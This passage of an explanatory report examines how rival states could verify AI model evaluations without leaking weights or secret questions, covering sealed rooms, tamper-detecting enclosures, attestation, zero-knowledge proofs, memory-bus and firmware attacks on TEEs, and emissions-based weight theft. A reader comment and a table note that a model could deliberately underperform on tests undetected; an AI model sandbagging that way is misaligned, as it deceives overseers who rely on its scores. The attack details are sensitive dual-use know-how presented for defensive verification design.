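| A's weights | Stay in the building | Stay in the country | Go abroad in encrypted form |
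| B's questions | Enter A's territory | Enter A's territory | Stay out of A's territory |
| Places to guard | One per data centre | One | One, plus any reserve sites |
| Control of the surroundings | A | A | The host state |
| If the agreement collapses | A can seize B's clusters | A can seize B's cluster | The host holds both states' hardware |

For a test with secret questions, one room in A is a better offer than 20 rooms, but it still favours A. The two states could balance this by each hosting the tests of its own models. Both would then keep their weights at home and expose their questions abroad. A state with no leading model would gain little from this and would have good reason to insist on a neutral site.

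### What the draft leaves open

Cankaya has not settled where to put B's terminal, the machine that sends requests and receives results. If it is in B, the line to it crosses A's territory, where A could delay or drop messages. Putting it in or near A's data centre would mean B has to protect it from A's engineers. He suggests that the taps could sign a running summary of their hashes so that B would notice a missing one, though this would not prevent the interference.

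Cankaya also asks how to supply the room with power, since A runs the building and a power cable can carry signals as well as current. Installation is also unresolved, because the conflict between certification and authentication arises for every machine B's technicians bring in, and A must make sure they bring in nothing else. Someone must also build the transmitter that puts data onto the fibre before the splitter, and all three clusters depend on it. Without answers, the two states might be unable to build the room even if they agreed on the design. Cankaya's fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, if the mathematics becomes efficient enough. These would let A prove facts about a computation without showing B's machines any confidential data.

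### Objections on LessWrong

Cankaya posted the draft on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, and asked for corrections. One reader argued that exact recomputation would force A to control every piece of software in its data centre and recheck everything after each update. The reader said this would burden honest work as well as cheating and push serious projects onto machines outside the agreement. Cankaya replied that the main programs for running models already give repeatable results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them. Replying to someone else, Cankaya advised starting with checks on the running of models and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

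False alarms are a harder problem. The draft suggests using AI inspectors to judge whether A has put a model to a forbidden use, but they will sometimes flag innocent work. If A cheated, it could make its violations look like the usual false alarms until B learned to ignore them. A multiple-choice test avoids most of this problem because a fixed rule determines the score. If B's questions need written answers and an AI model grades them, false alarms become a problem again, and three clusters running the same grader would all repeat its mistakes.

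Another reader objected that A could build a data centre that B does not know about. Cankaya agreed and said the problem was important, but that it was outside the scope of the draft and needed a political solution more than a technical one.

One comment pointed out that the draft treats only the two states as adversaries, while the model itself might also be deceptive. Fear of exposure may not deter a model as it deters a government. Exact recomputation would not reveal that a model was deliberately doing badly on B's questions, because all three clusters would reproduce the same bad answers and agree on the score.

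## The case for doing without joint guards

The neutral site and the guarded room both require people from rival states to work beside the same machine. Guards are expensive, and a government can bribe or threaten them. Three proposals would avoid permanent joint custody by relying on a box that detects tampering, a reputable operator, or a mathematical proof.

### A box that destroys its own keys

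Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building the protection into the box around the chip. Their design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), builds on a concept by co-author David Dalrymple. The box holds an AI chip, its memory and a small second computer called the guarantee processor. Data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt the data and sign statements about what the chip has done. The processor's design would be open source so that every state could check it. If somebody tries to open the box, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the signing key.

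*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) had already described how such a box could run a test like the one A and B want. As at the neutral site, both states would check the program beforehand and send their files encrypted. The box could be in A's building with no guard from B, because nobody could forge a score without the signing key.

The simplest sensor is a thin wire that zigzags through the walls. A drill that cuts or moves the wire changes its resistance or capacitance, and the circuit can react within milliseconds. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, odd voltages and rapid temperature changes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a radio that emits waves inside the enclosure and measures how they reflect, since a breach would probably change the pattern. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is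 off, and the 2024 design wipes the keys if the battery fails too.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) removes the need for a battery. It is a component with tiny, random manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce, such as variations in the electrical properties of a mesh inside the wall. The box measures these properties whenever it needs its key and calculates the key from them. If someone damages the mesh, the measurements change and the box can no longer produce the key.

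*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out two weaknesses. The calculation may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the box also has active sensors. The key also has to travel along wires and sit in registers while the box uses it, where an attacker with a fine enough probe might read it. Designers could place those wires so that nobody can reach them without first destroying the mesh.

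A cheaper enclosure would only leave evidence of tampering, and it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Inspectors could rely on seals and round-the-clock cameras, as they do for nuclear material, and most data centres already have the cameras. However, attackers can apparently defeat some of the seals used in the Cold War.

Evidence of tampering protects the score much better than it protects the secrets, because the two states can repeat a compromised test but can't undo a theft. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats lasting evidence as the realistic goal against states, but it addresses a state that attacks its own chips to escape a rule, and discovering that kind of attack late is still useful.

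The enclosure has to release heat without leaving an opening for a probe, and a single Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. One solution is to keep a loop of liquid inside the enclosure and pass its heat through the wall to a second loop outside.

Repairs are another problem, because a box that technicians can open is easier to attack. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a 72-GPU rack would have one about every 26 days. A week-long test would usually finish without one, and a few spare GPUs could cover some of the failures, but everyday use in a sealed rack would be much harder.

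False alarms are also less serious in a test than in everyday use. If a sudden temperature change wipes the box, A and B still have their originals and can load them again. But whoever holds the box could stall the test by setting off the sensors deliberately and blaming a cooling fault.

### How well such boxes resist states

The closest existing products are small devices that protect cryptographic keys. In 2025 *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counted four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, at the highest of the four levels of FIPS 140, the American standard for such products. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although researchers extracted a key from an older IBM model. The lack of a public break is weak evidence that the devices are secure, because the manufacturers publish little about their defences and a state that had found a way in would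 keep it secret.

The 2024 flexHEG report called it unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. A year later, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* said that they probably could, though it could not estimate the cost per device.

The cost of breaking into each device matters a great deal if the devices enforce a limit on training, because a cheater may have to open thousands of them. It matters much less for a confidential evaluation, in which a single rack holds the whole model. Even an attack that costs $100 million per device could be worth the money if it yields the weights of a leading model.

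*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower device called a secure weight module, which would store the weights, run the model and do little else. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, so an attacker would have far fewer flaws to look for. The paper notes that the current version of FIPS 140 was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production.

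A short test makes the box easier to protect. The secrets might be inside for only a week, so an attacker has to break in during that week or tamper with the box beforehand without leaving a trace. One possible compromise is for both states to guard the box only from delivery until it has wiped its keys. They would still need joint custody, but only for a few weeks a year.

### An operator that vouches for the machine

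An attestation shows that a genuine chip is running the agreed program, but not where the chip is. Someone could run the program in a workshop with probes attached to the memory, and both states would still receive a valid attestation. This worry grew after researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could defeat current TEEs.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, add a second signature, from the company that runs the data centre. Their method uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records which software a computer loads as it starts:

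1. The operator certifies the key of the TPM in each of its machines.
2. As a machine starts, its TPM and the processor's TEE each record the software.
3. Each signs a report of its record.
4. The customer traces the processor's signature to the manufacturer and the TPM's signature to the operator.
5. The customer compares the two records to confirm that both reports came from the same machine.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) does without the TPM. Each processor has a unique identity number, which appears in its attestation or in the manufacturer's certificate. The operator signs a certificate for each number, and the customer checks that the number in the operator's certificate matches the processor's. On Intel processors this adds about five milliseconds to the ordinary check. The operator can cancel a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer, for example when it sells a machine.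 Sakurai's program covers processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, but not the GPUs on which most of A's model would run.

Both methods are cheap, and A and B would not have to build anything. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" because its operator would lose more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its own customers than it could gain. This argument works well for a bank that rents computers in the cloud, since a provider with thousands of customers would be foolish to risk its business to read one bank's files.

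Trusting the operator to protect its reputation is a poor answer for a state, because the operator's government can order the company to let government engineers in and keep quiet about it. A rival's best model may be worth far more to that government than one company's reputation. The certificates would all remain valid, since the machine would still be where the operator said it was. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and those are the attackers A and B fear most. An operator from a third country would help only if both states also trusted that country's government.

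A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, comes closer to what rivals need. Its members are several independent organisations that keep a shared register of where each chip is. Members can inspect a machine in person, and adding an entry takes a majority vote. A and B would have to require a unanimous vote instead, for the same reason that all the clusters in Cankaya's sealed room have to agree.

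The two states could also use the idea at a jointly guarded site. Each state would sign its own certificate for every processor in the room and refuse to send secrets to any processor that doesn't have both signatures. This would stop anyone from passing off a machine elsewhere as the guarded one, but they would still need the guards.

### A proof instead of a trusted machine

Cankaya's fallback for the sealed room is a zero-knowledge proof. A could run the model on its own computers, publish the score and prove that the agreed program produced it, without revealing anything else. B could check the proof at home, so it would not need to trust A's chips, the operator or the building.

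This is possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose A claims that table *P* is the product of tables *M* and *N*. Instead of repeating the multiplication, B can pick a random column of numbers *r* and check whether

*P* × *r* = *M* × (*N* × *r*)

If *P* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided B picks its numbers from a large enough range. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion for multiplying the tables the ordinary way. A zero-knowledge proof uses related shortcuts, but A first commits to the tables, and B checks the commitments without seeing the numbers in the tables.

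For A and B, an evaluation could go like this:

1. A commits to its weights.
2. B sends A the questions.
3. The two states jointly choose the random numbers that the model will use to pick its words.
4. A runs the model and produces a score and a proof.
5. B checks the proof against the commitment.

Without the third step, A could run the model again and again until it happened to give harmless answers, and then prove that run.

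The drawback is that A sees the questions, because it needs them to run the model. The proof protects only A's secrets. Other cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but they are even slower for large models.

Proving is also slow. In 2024 the *zkLLM* system by Sun, Li and Zhang took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, although the proof was less than 200 kilobytes. In 2025 *zkGPT*, by Qu and colleagues, proved a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Proving has been getting faster, so both figures may overstate the time needed in late 2026.

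Even the 2024 figure would not rule out a short test. If proving time rises in proportion to the number of weights used, a model that uses 100 billion weights on each token would need about two hours per question. B's 400 questions would occupy one machine for about a month, or 32 machines for a day. But if the model wrote two million tokens in a hacking test, the text would be about a thousand times as long as those in the *zkLLM* experiments, and proving a single attempt might take 80 days of machine time or more.

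| Evaluation | Could a zero-knowledge proof cover it? |
|---|---|
| Published questions with fixed answers | Yes |
| Secret questions that B can afford to lose after one use | Yes, if A commits to its weights first |
| Questions that A must never see | No |
| Written answers graded by another AI model | Yes, but A must also prove the grader's work and will see how it grades |
| Hacking in a simulated network | In principle, but A must prove the simulation too, at great cost |
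| Hacking with live outside tools | Only the model's own steps, not what the tools did |
| Whether the model is deliberately underperforming | No, the proof shows only what it answered |

B could therefore use proofs for routine tests, whose questions it can replace, and keep a guarded site for questions about pathogens. A's weights would then have to leave A's own machines less often. If a proof failed, A would also find it hard to blame B, because B would never have touched the hardware.

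### Whether any site can withstand a determined state

Sceptics doubt that any hardware is safe from a state that wants its contents badly enough. The RAND Corporation's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* provides the usual scale, with five security levels for increasingly capable attackers. A system at the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

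*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that begins to turn that level into detailed requirements. It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public research. The attackers have several years, up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. The task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

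An unguarded box would face this kind of attacker with much weaker defences than the draft requires, because the draft relies heavily on people and buildings. It requires shielded, windowless rooms, double doors that admit one person at a time, and two authorised people present whenever anyone is inside. It also requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that a thief who gets past every other defence still cannot take the weights quickly. That limit would do little to protect B's file of questions, which is much smaller.

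Testing a site would not settle whether it could withstand an attack by a state with large resources. Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial service can fully simulate such an attack. A and B could ask their own intelligence agencies to try, but an agency that found a flaw might keep it secret to use later.

The main reply is that a covert adversary needs only to be deterred. The cost of the attack counts as well as the risk of exposure, so the earlier condition becomes

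*p* × *C* + *K* > *G*

where *K* is what the attack costs. Suppose A's weights are worth $10 billion to B, an attack costs $1 billion, and getting caught would cost B $30 billion. Any chance of detection above 30% is then enough to deter B. A box with good seals and regular inspections might achieve that even if B's engineers could eventually open it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes a similar argument and cites the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that made cheating less attractive without perfect verification. The convention is a poor example because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

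Deterrence also depends on B wanting the agreement to continue. If B has already decided to leave, exposure does it very little harm, and *K* has to exceed *G* on its own. With *K* at $1 billion and *G* at $10 billion, the box would be far too weak. A could reasonably accept an unguarded box in B for an old model, or for one it planned to publish anyway, but it would have good reason to insist on guards for its best model.

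## Which attacks joint guarding stops and which it leaves

The argument for posting guards beside the machine depends on how much harm someone can do by touching it. In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which show that current server processors offer little protection against someone who has opened the server. In each, the attacker fits a small device on the memory bus, the wiring between a processor and its separate memory chips. The processor encrypts everything it sends along those wires, but the attacks worked anyway, using equipment a hobbyist could afford.

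### Three attacks on the memory bus

The attacks targeted Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the main TEEs in commercial servers. The cheapest attack is Battering RAM, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. KU Leuven puts the cost of the device at less than 50 euros. The same team had shown a related attack in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The new device gets past those fixes because it behaves normally while the machine starts and only starts tampering later, according to The Hacker News (2025). It can then read protected memory, corrupt it, or feed the processor an old copy of its own data.

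WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only listens. A second report by The Hacker News (2025) puts its cost at about $1,000.

Both attacks work on DDR4, an older type of memory. The WireTap team then attacked DDR5, which current servers use. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand equipment and extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestations. The machine had every security update, and Intel's systems rated it fully trustworthy. With that key, the researchers could sign a valid report for a program running with no protection.

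| Attack | Hardware affected | Equipment cost | Access needed | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 servers with Intel SGX or AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Power to read and alter protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 servers with third-generation Intel Xeons | About $1,000 | Access to the memory bus | Secrets from SGX, including attestation keys |
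| TEE.fail | DDR5 servers with recent Intel Xeons or AMD Zen 5 processors | Under $1,000 | Access to the memory bus and control of the operating system | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD machine |

Protecting the attestation key better would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain system that keeps one master key inside SGX on every participating machine. They obtained the master key without using the attestation key, by reading a different secret directly from protected memory. The key that decrypts A's weights in a confidential evaluation could be exposed in the same way.

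The price matters because defenders had relied on such attacks being expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could learn which parts of memory a protected program was using. Chuang and colleagues cite about $170,000 for equipment of that kind and call such estimates vastly exaggerated. A security plan for rival states should therefore assume that money is no obstacle to this kind of attack.

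### Why the encryption gives way

The three attacks share a root cause. The processor encrypts data *m*, at memory address *a*, with a key *K*:

*c* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *m*)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext *c* appears on the wires twice, because the encryption has no other input that changes between writes.

Suppose the evaluation program records "pass" or "fail" for each of B's questions at the same address, overwriting the previous entry each time. Someone watching the wires sees the encrypted values X, X, Y, X. They cannot decrypt them, but they know that the third answer differed from the others. If they learn from another source that the model passed the first question, they can work out every result. A cryptographic key is similarly at risk because a processor handles it in small pieces that can take only a few values.

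The remedy is to add a number *n* that changes with every write:

*c* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *n*, *m*)

Repeated data then looks different each time. If the processor also checks *n*, it can recognise an old copy of its data. Battering RAM exploits the lack of this check. Intel's earlier SGX for consumer machines worked in a similar way and resisted this class of attack. Sakurai notes that Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow. It also supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, while the server version supports up to a terabyte, roughly the size of a model with a trillion weights.

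Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that no update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory. A real fix needs new chips, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for them. For a test in the next year or two, A and B should assume that anyone who can put a device on the memory bus can obtain the processor's secrets.

### Borrowing an Nvidia attestation

Most of A's model would run on GPUs, so the result for Nvidia's confidential mode is especially relevant. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented it with a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer. Both passed the checks, while the work ran with no TEE protection. They did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip.

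The Nvidia report proved that a genuine GPU existed somewhere, but the only evidence that it was attached to this machine came from the processor's report, and the researchers had stolen the processor's key. If A had relied on the two reports, it would have sent its weights to an unprotected computer.

The experiment doesn't show whether someone could read the GPU's own memory, because the device was on the server's memory bus. Nvidia gives no assurance that they couldn't, because its threat model for the H100 generation excludes sophisticated physical attacks, as Harack and colleagues noted.

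### What the manufacturers leave to the building

Intel and AMD both encrypt memory to defeat passive physical attacks, such as reading the memory chips after someone cuts the power, but Rezabek and colleagues point out that both companies' threat models explicitly exclude active tampering with the memory bus. Intel keeps to that position in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

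In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objects to this defence, arguing that physical access is exactly what these products should resist. Many customers would agree, since companies often use TEEs so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the machine.

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), AMD's design assumes that a cloud company might attack through the software it runs but will not attack the hardware in its own building. That assumption is workable for a commercial cloud, where a rogue administrator is a more likely threat than a company-wide plot, but it makes no sense for state B, whose government could direct both the administrators and the engineers.

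AMD sometimes patches attacks it has not promised to stop. In December 2025 it released firmware updates against a physical attack on its security processor, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as outside the threat model. No such update is available for attacks on the memory bus, such as Battering RAM. Researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that software and firmware cannot fix the flaw behind it, and Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically. The manufacturers are in effect asking customers to keep the machines in a guarded room, though they probably had ordinary data-centre security in mind.

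### Machines outside the guarded room

Guards cannot stop B from buying a server of the same model, extracting its attestation key at home and passing that machine off as the guarded one. The two states can prevent this with the double certificates described earlier, which amount to a list of the processors in the room. A key stolen from another machine is useless because the manufacturer's certificate ties it to a processor that isn't on the list. Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE users began introducing such lists after learning of their attack.

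The list fails if someone was alone with a listed processor before it reached the room, because they could have taken its key then. Sakurai leaves such supply-chain compromise out of scope, but suggests that the data an attacker could use to forge reports be reset when the machine goes into service. Intel's SGX has a function for this. A and B could watch the reset together, and would do best to start joint custody before anyone first switches the machine on.

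### Attacks that need no hands on the machine

Another attack is more troubling for a plan that relies on guards, because it doesn't require opening the case. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's Milan server processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host software and the ability to change the machine's firmware, which an administrator can often do over a network.

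The root secret matters because AMD uses it to stop a machine from lying about its firmware version. The processor derives a different signing secret for each version by applying a hash function *H* repeatedly. In simplified form, the secret for version *v* is

*s*(*v*) = *H* applied 255 − *v* times to the root secret

When AMD fixes a flaw in its firmware, it raises the version number, and customers can refuse older versions. The secret for version 10 is the root secret hashed 245 times, and the secret for version 11 is the same root secret hashed 244 times. A hash cannot be reversed, so someone who breaks into version 10 cannot work back to the secret for version 11. But an attacker with the root secret can calculate the signing secret for every version, so a machine with old, broken firmware can produce a valid report that it runs the latest version.

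Guards around a Milan server would see nothing unusual during such an attack. If B had the server for a while before delivery, B could extract the root secret then and later forge reports that appear to come from a processor on the agreed list. Resetting the machine would not help, because the secret is a permanent part of the chip. Preventing the attack in future chips requires changing the hardware or the start-up code, which is fixed at manufacture. A and B can simply avoid Milan, but they can't know whether a newer processor has a similar unpublished flaw.

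The Milan result also shows that an attack that once needed physical access can later work without it. Shen and Qin cite work from 2021 that obtained the same kind of secret by disturbing a chip's power supply, which usually meant opening the case. Five years later, the Milan attack needed only software. Memory attacks have changed in a similar way. Earlier ones required opening the computer, but researchers at Birmingham and Durham found that some consumer memory modules let an attacker defeat Windows 11's strongest defences remotely, as described in University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026). The finding concerns PCs, not evaluation servers, but a site that relies on guards to stop every memory attack could one day face one that works remotely.

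An air gap helps more against software attacks than adding guards does. Both states should also have to approve every change to the firmware. Even with both measures, an attack can still come in with A's model or B's questions, which the site has to accept. Asad and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit a flaw in the protected program by sending it malicious input through a legitimate channel. B's encrypted question file could carry such input, and A's guards cannot inspect the file without reading the questions.

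Suppose B hides an attack in the file and takes over the evaluation program. B can then read the weights inside the machine, but the score is too short to carry them out of the room, so they are safe as long as there is no hidden way out. B can also set the score to whatever it likes, though separate clusters like those in Cankaya's sealed room might catch the forgery.

### Seven kinds of attack under four arrangements

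The table compares what each arrangement adds to the chip's own defences. "Sole host" means one rival keeps the machine. "Neutral site" means a third party runs and guards the building, with no resident guards from A or B. "Joint guard" means both states have people and instruments beside the machine at all times, wherever it is. "Sealed rack" means the machine has seals and sensors but no guards. The entries are judgements that assume the guards do their job.

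| Attack | Sole host | Neutral site | Joint guard | Sealed, unguarded rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device on the memory bus | Untouched: the host can open the machine at leisure | Stopped: neither rival can reach the machine | Stopped: each state can intervene if the other opens it | Made detectable: the intruder has to break a seal |
| Chip probing | Untouched: the host has time and a laboratory | Stopped: neither rival can take a chip away | Stopped: no chip leaves without both states' consent | Made detectable: a chip is missing or damaged |
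| Software | Untouched: the host controls the surrounding software | Untouched: guards cannot see a malicious command | Untouched: the attack can arrive inside an approved file | Untouched: software breaks no seal |
| Emissions | Untouched: the host can put receivers anywhere | Untouched: someone may listen from next door | Untouched: guards do not control the land outside | Untouched: a receiver need not touch the rack |
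| Induced faults | Untouched: the host controls power and cooling | Untouched: the site operator controls them | Made detectable: both states can meter the supply | Made detectable: sensors can record disturbances |
| Altered supply | Untouched: the flaw is already inside | Untouched: neutral staff install the same parts | Untouched: guards protect the altered part too | Untouched: the seal closes around the flaw |
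| Insider | Untouched: the staff answer to the host | Untouched: a bribed technician has the access that A and B lack | Made detectable: each state watches the other's people | Made detectable: an insider also has to break the seal |

A neutral site and a joint guard both stop a rival's engineers from reaching the memory bus, but a neutral site alone is more exposed to insiders. A technician there could fit a device for B during a routine repair, with nobody from A in the room. Harack and colleagues avoid this gap by putting the machine on neutral ground under joint control.

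As with the tamper-evident enclosures, detecting the theft of a secret is much less useful than preventing it. A might learn from a broken seal on Friday that someone opened the rack on Tuesday, and by then B may have the weights. Joint guards can trigger an alarm or wipe the keys while the attacker is still removing the cover.

Even a well-guarded site would still need shielding against radio leaks and some way to establish the hardware's origin.

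### From the laboratory to a guarded room

The memory-bus attacks prove that current chips' built-in protections can be defeated, but they are much weaker evidence of what an attacker could do under guard. The researchers controlled their own machines, could restart them after a failed attempt, and had nobody trying to stop them. None of the three projects tested whether someone could fit the device while a hostile guard watched.

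A news report that Schneier quotes describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. A technician alone with the rack could find that much time, but would struggle to carry out the attack unnoticed with a guard from the other state standing beside it. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, so guards could watch the hardware while a separate rule required both states to approve any software change.

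KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. This is a serious concern in an ordinary data centre, where technicians often work unobserved. In a jointly guarded room, cameras would record the technician opening the machine, and a device left inside would still be there at the next inspection. A device fitted before delivery is harder to detect, because the guards might take it for a normal part unless they had compared the machine with a trusted example.

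Cheap equipment makes a covert attack only slightly more attractive. In the earlier example, a $1 billion attack on A's weights was worthwhile only if the chance of detection was below 30%. If the attack costs $1,000, that threshold rises to about 33%. Nearly all the deterrence comes from the chance of getting caught, so the quality of the guarding matters much more than the price of the equipment.

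Nobody has published a measurement of that chance for a room guarded by two rivals. A trial could provide a rough estimate by having a test team try to fit dummy devices while guards from two institutions kept watch. If the guards caught all 60 attempts, A and B could be 95% confident that they would miss no more than about 5% of similar attempts. The true miss rate could be higher, because a state would have years to think of something the test team hadn't tried. But A and B would at least know whether their guards could catch the attacks that are already public.

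## Can signals leaking from the hardware be held low enough?

A guard who can spot a technician opening a rack can't see the radio waves leaving it. As a chip works, billions of tiny switches turn on and off, changing the current through it. The wiring acts as small antennas, emitting radio waves that vary with the current. The power cable carries some of the variation out of the room, and some components hum as the current changes. Metal pipes and the water in them can carry vibrations and electrical signals. Because all these signals depend on what the chip is computing, a good enough recording may reveal the data.

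Intelligence agencies have known about such leaks for decades. According to MIRI, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its allies found that computer screens and their cables gave off radio waves from which an eavesdropper could rebuild the picture. In 1985 the researcher Wim van Eck showed publicly that someone could do this from a van parked outside. The NSA's code name for the subject, TEMPEST, has become a common label for shielded rooms and equipment. Some of its specifications are still secret.

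### Who could listen

Almost everyone at a joint site has some way to pick up leaking signals. The host state can put a receiver in the building next door. The site operator can fit a meter to the power cable or a vibration sensor to a coolant pipe without entering the guarded room. The guards stand near the rack for hours, so each state would want to search the other's guards for electronics.

Sensors that one state installs as a safeguard are harder to deal with. A radio sensor that B installs beside the rack is also a good receiver, in the best position in the building to pick up leaking signals. A meter that checks whether anyone is disturbing the power supply also records how much power A's model uses. Cankaya wants such sensors to send out only an alarm. This limits what B learns during the test, but a sensor with a memory could still hold a recording when B's technicians take it home.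 A would probably insist that the sensors either store nothing or be destroyed afterwards.

### What ordinary GPUs leak

The most detailed results on accidental leakage come from small chips. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two Nvidia Jetson modules, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. They opened each device, held a probe at the chip and recorded its emissions while it processed random inputs. For each unknown weight, they calculated the signal each possible value should produce and picked the value whose signal best matched the recordings.

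Recording took ten days on the older module and one day on the newer one. After that, each weight took five or six minutes. At five minutes each, a trillion weights would take one computer about 9.5 million years. The work is easy to split between machines, but even a million of them would need almost ten years.

A later paper, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), attacked the Tensor Cores, the part of an Nvidia GPU that does most of the arithmetic in a language model. It needed at most a few hundred thousand recordings, where *BarraCUDA* had needed millions, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on a Jetson Orin Nano.

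*Kraken* also describes an attempt from further away, with an antenna one metre from the target and behind glass. The target was an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, running the small language model Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers tried to identify one weight in each of three tables, assuming that they already knew the seven weights before it. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one table and within the top dozen in the other two. The paper describes the distant attack as not yet practical and says that metal shielding would stop it.

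B would have an advantage over most thieves, because both attacks require knowing the model's inputs and B wrote the questions. If the model answers 400 questions at 500 tokens each, it uses its weights about 200,000 times, a tenth of the number of recordings in the one-metre experiment. A hacking test in which the model writes two million tokens would match that number, but without the exact repeats that let the researchers average out the noise. Signals from a rack of 72 GPUs working at once would also be much harder to interpret than those from a single card.

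Power readings contain less detail, but they still closely track the chip's work. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) reports that an Nvidia H100's measured power jumps when a request reaches the model and drops when the answer is complete. In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues read the built-in power and temperature sensors of an Nvidia A40 seven times a second. They identified a model's family with over 89% accuracy on average, and details of its design, such as the number of layers, every time. Nvidia responded that customers should switch off these readings for sensitive work.

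The text a model has processed can also affect its power use. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, gave a model private text and then sent it harmless public requests. They could infer the age of the text's author from the power draw of the whole A100 GPU. This reveals far less than recovering the text itself would, but B would not want A to learn even the subject of its questions.

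All three power studies used the GPU's own sensors, which A and B can disable. A meter on the rack's power cable is harder to rule out, but it would show only the combined load of all the GPUs.

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) comes closer to reading text. Its classifier identified which of 50 words a language model on a small device had produced with 97.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 2%. A real model isn't limited to 50 words, so the task would be much harder in practice. A simpler method reached only 6.6% on the same words. That gap is more worrying than the accuracy itself, because it suggests that a recording that looks useless today may become readable with better software. A state that fears eavesdropping therefore has to prevent the recording, or at least make sure that nobody keeps it.

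None of these experiments recovered weights from a data-centre GPU. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most physical attacks on language-model systems have targeted single-piece chips, not processors assembled from several smaller chips. Larger hardware is probably harder to attack, but intelligence agencies have better equipment than university laboratories and do not publish their results.

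### Hardware that transmits on purpose

An attacker who can control what the machine emits has a much easier task. If malicious code in B's question file took over the evaluation program, it could use ordinary computer parts to secretly transmit the weights. Somebody might also have hidden a transmitter in the equipment before delivery.

MIRI's May 2026 survey collects the data rates that researchers have demonstrated or that physics appears to allow. Cankaya wrote it about a state smuggling data out of its own monitored data centre, but a thief in an evaluation room could use the same paths. The table adds how long each path would take to carry a terabyte, or about a trillion weights.

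| Path | Rate in the survey | Time for a terabyte | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from ordinary memory chips | 300 kbit/s at point-blank range, 100 kbit/s through 15 cm of concrete | 10 months to 2.5 years | Metal enclosure |
| Sound in air | 800 kbit/s at 0.7 m, 180 kbit/s at 6 m | 4 to 17 months | Enclosure with bends in the air ducts |
| Vibration through solid metal | 17 Mbit/s through 6 cm of steel | 5 days | Gaps between racks, and soft mountings |
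| Sound through steel and water | 4 Mbit/s | 3 weeks | A break in the water |
| Power cable | Several Mbit/s with added hardware, 1 kbit/s with software alone | Weeks to 250 years | Filters and added noise |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kbit/s (estimate) | Months or longer | Electrical grounding |
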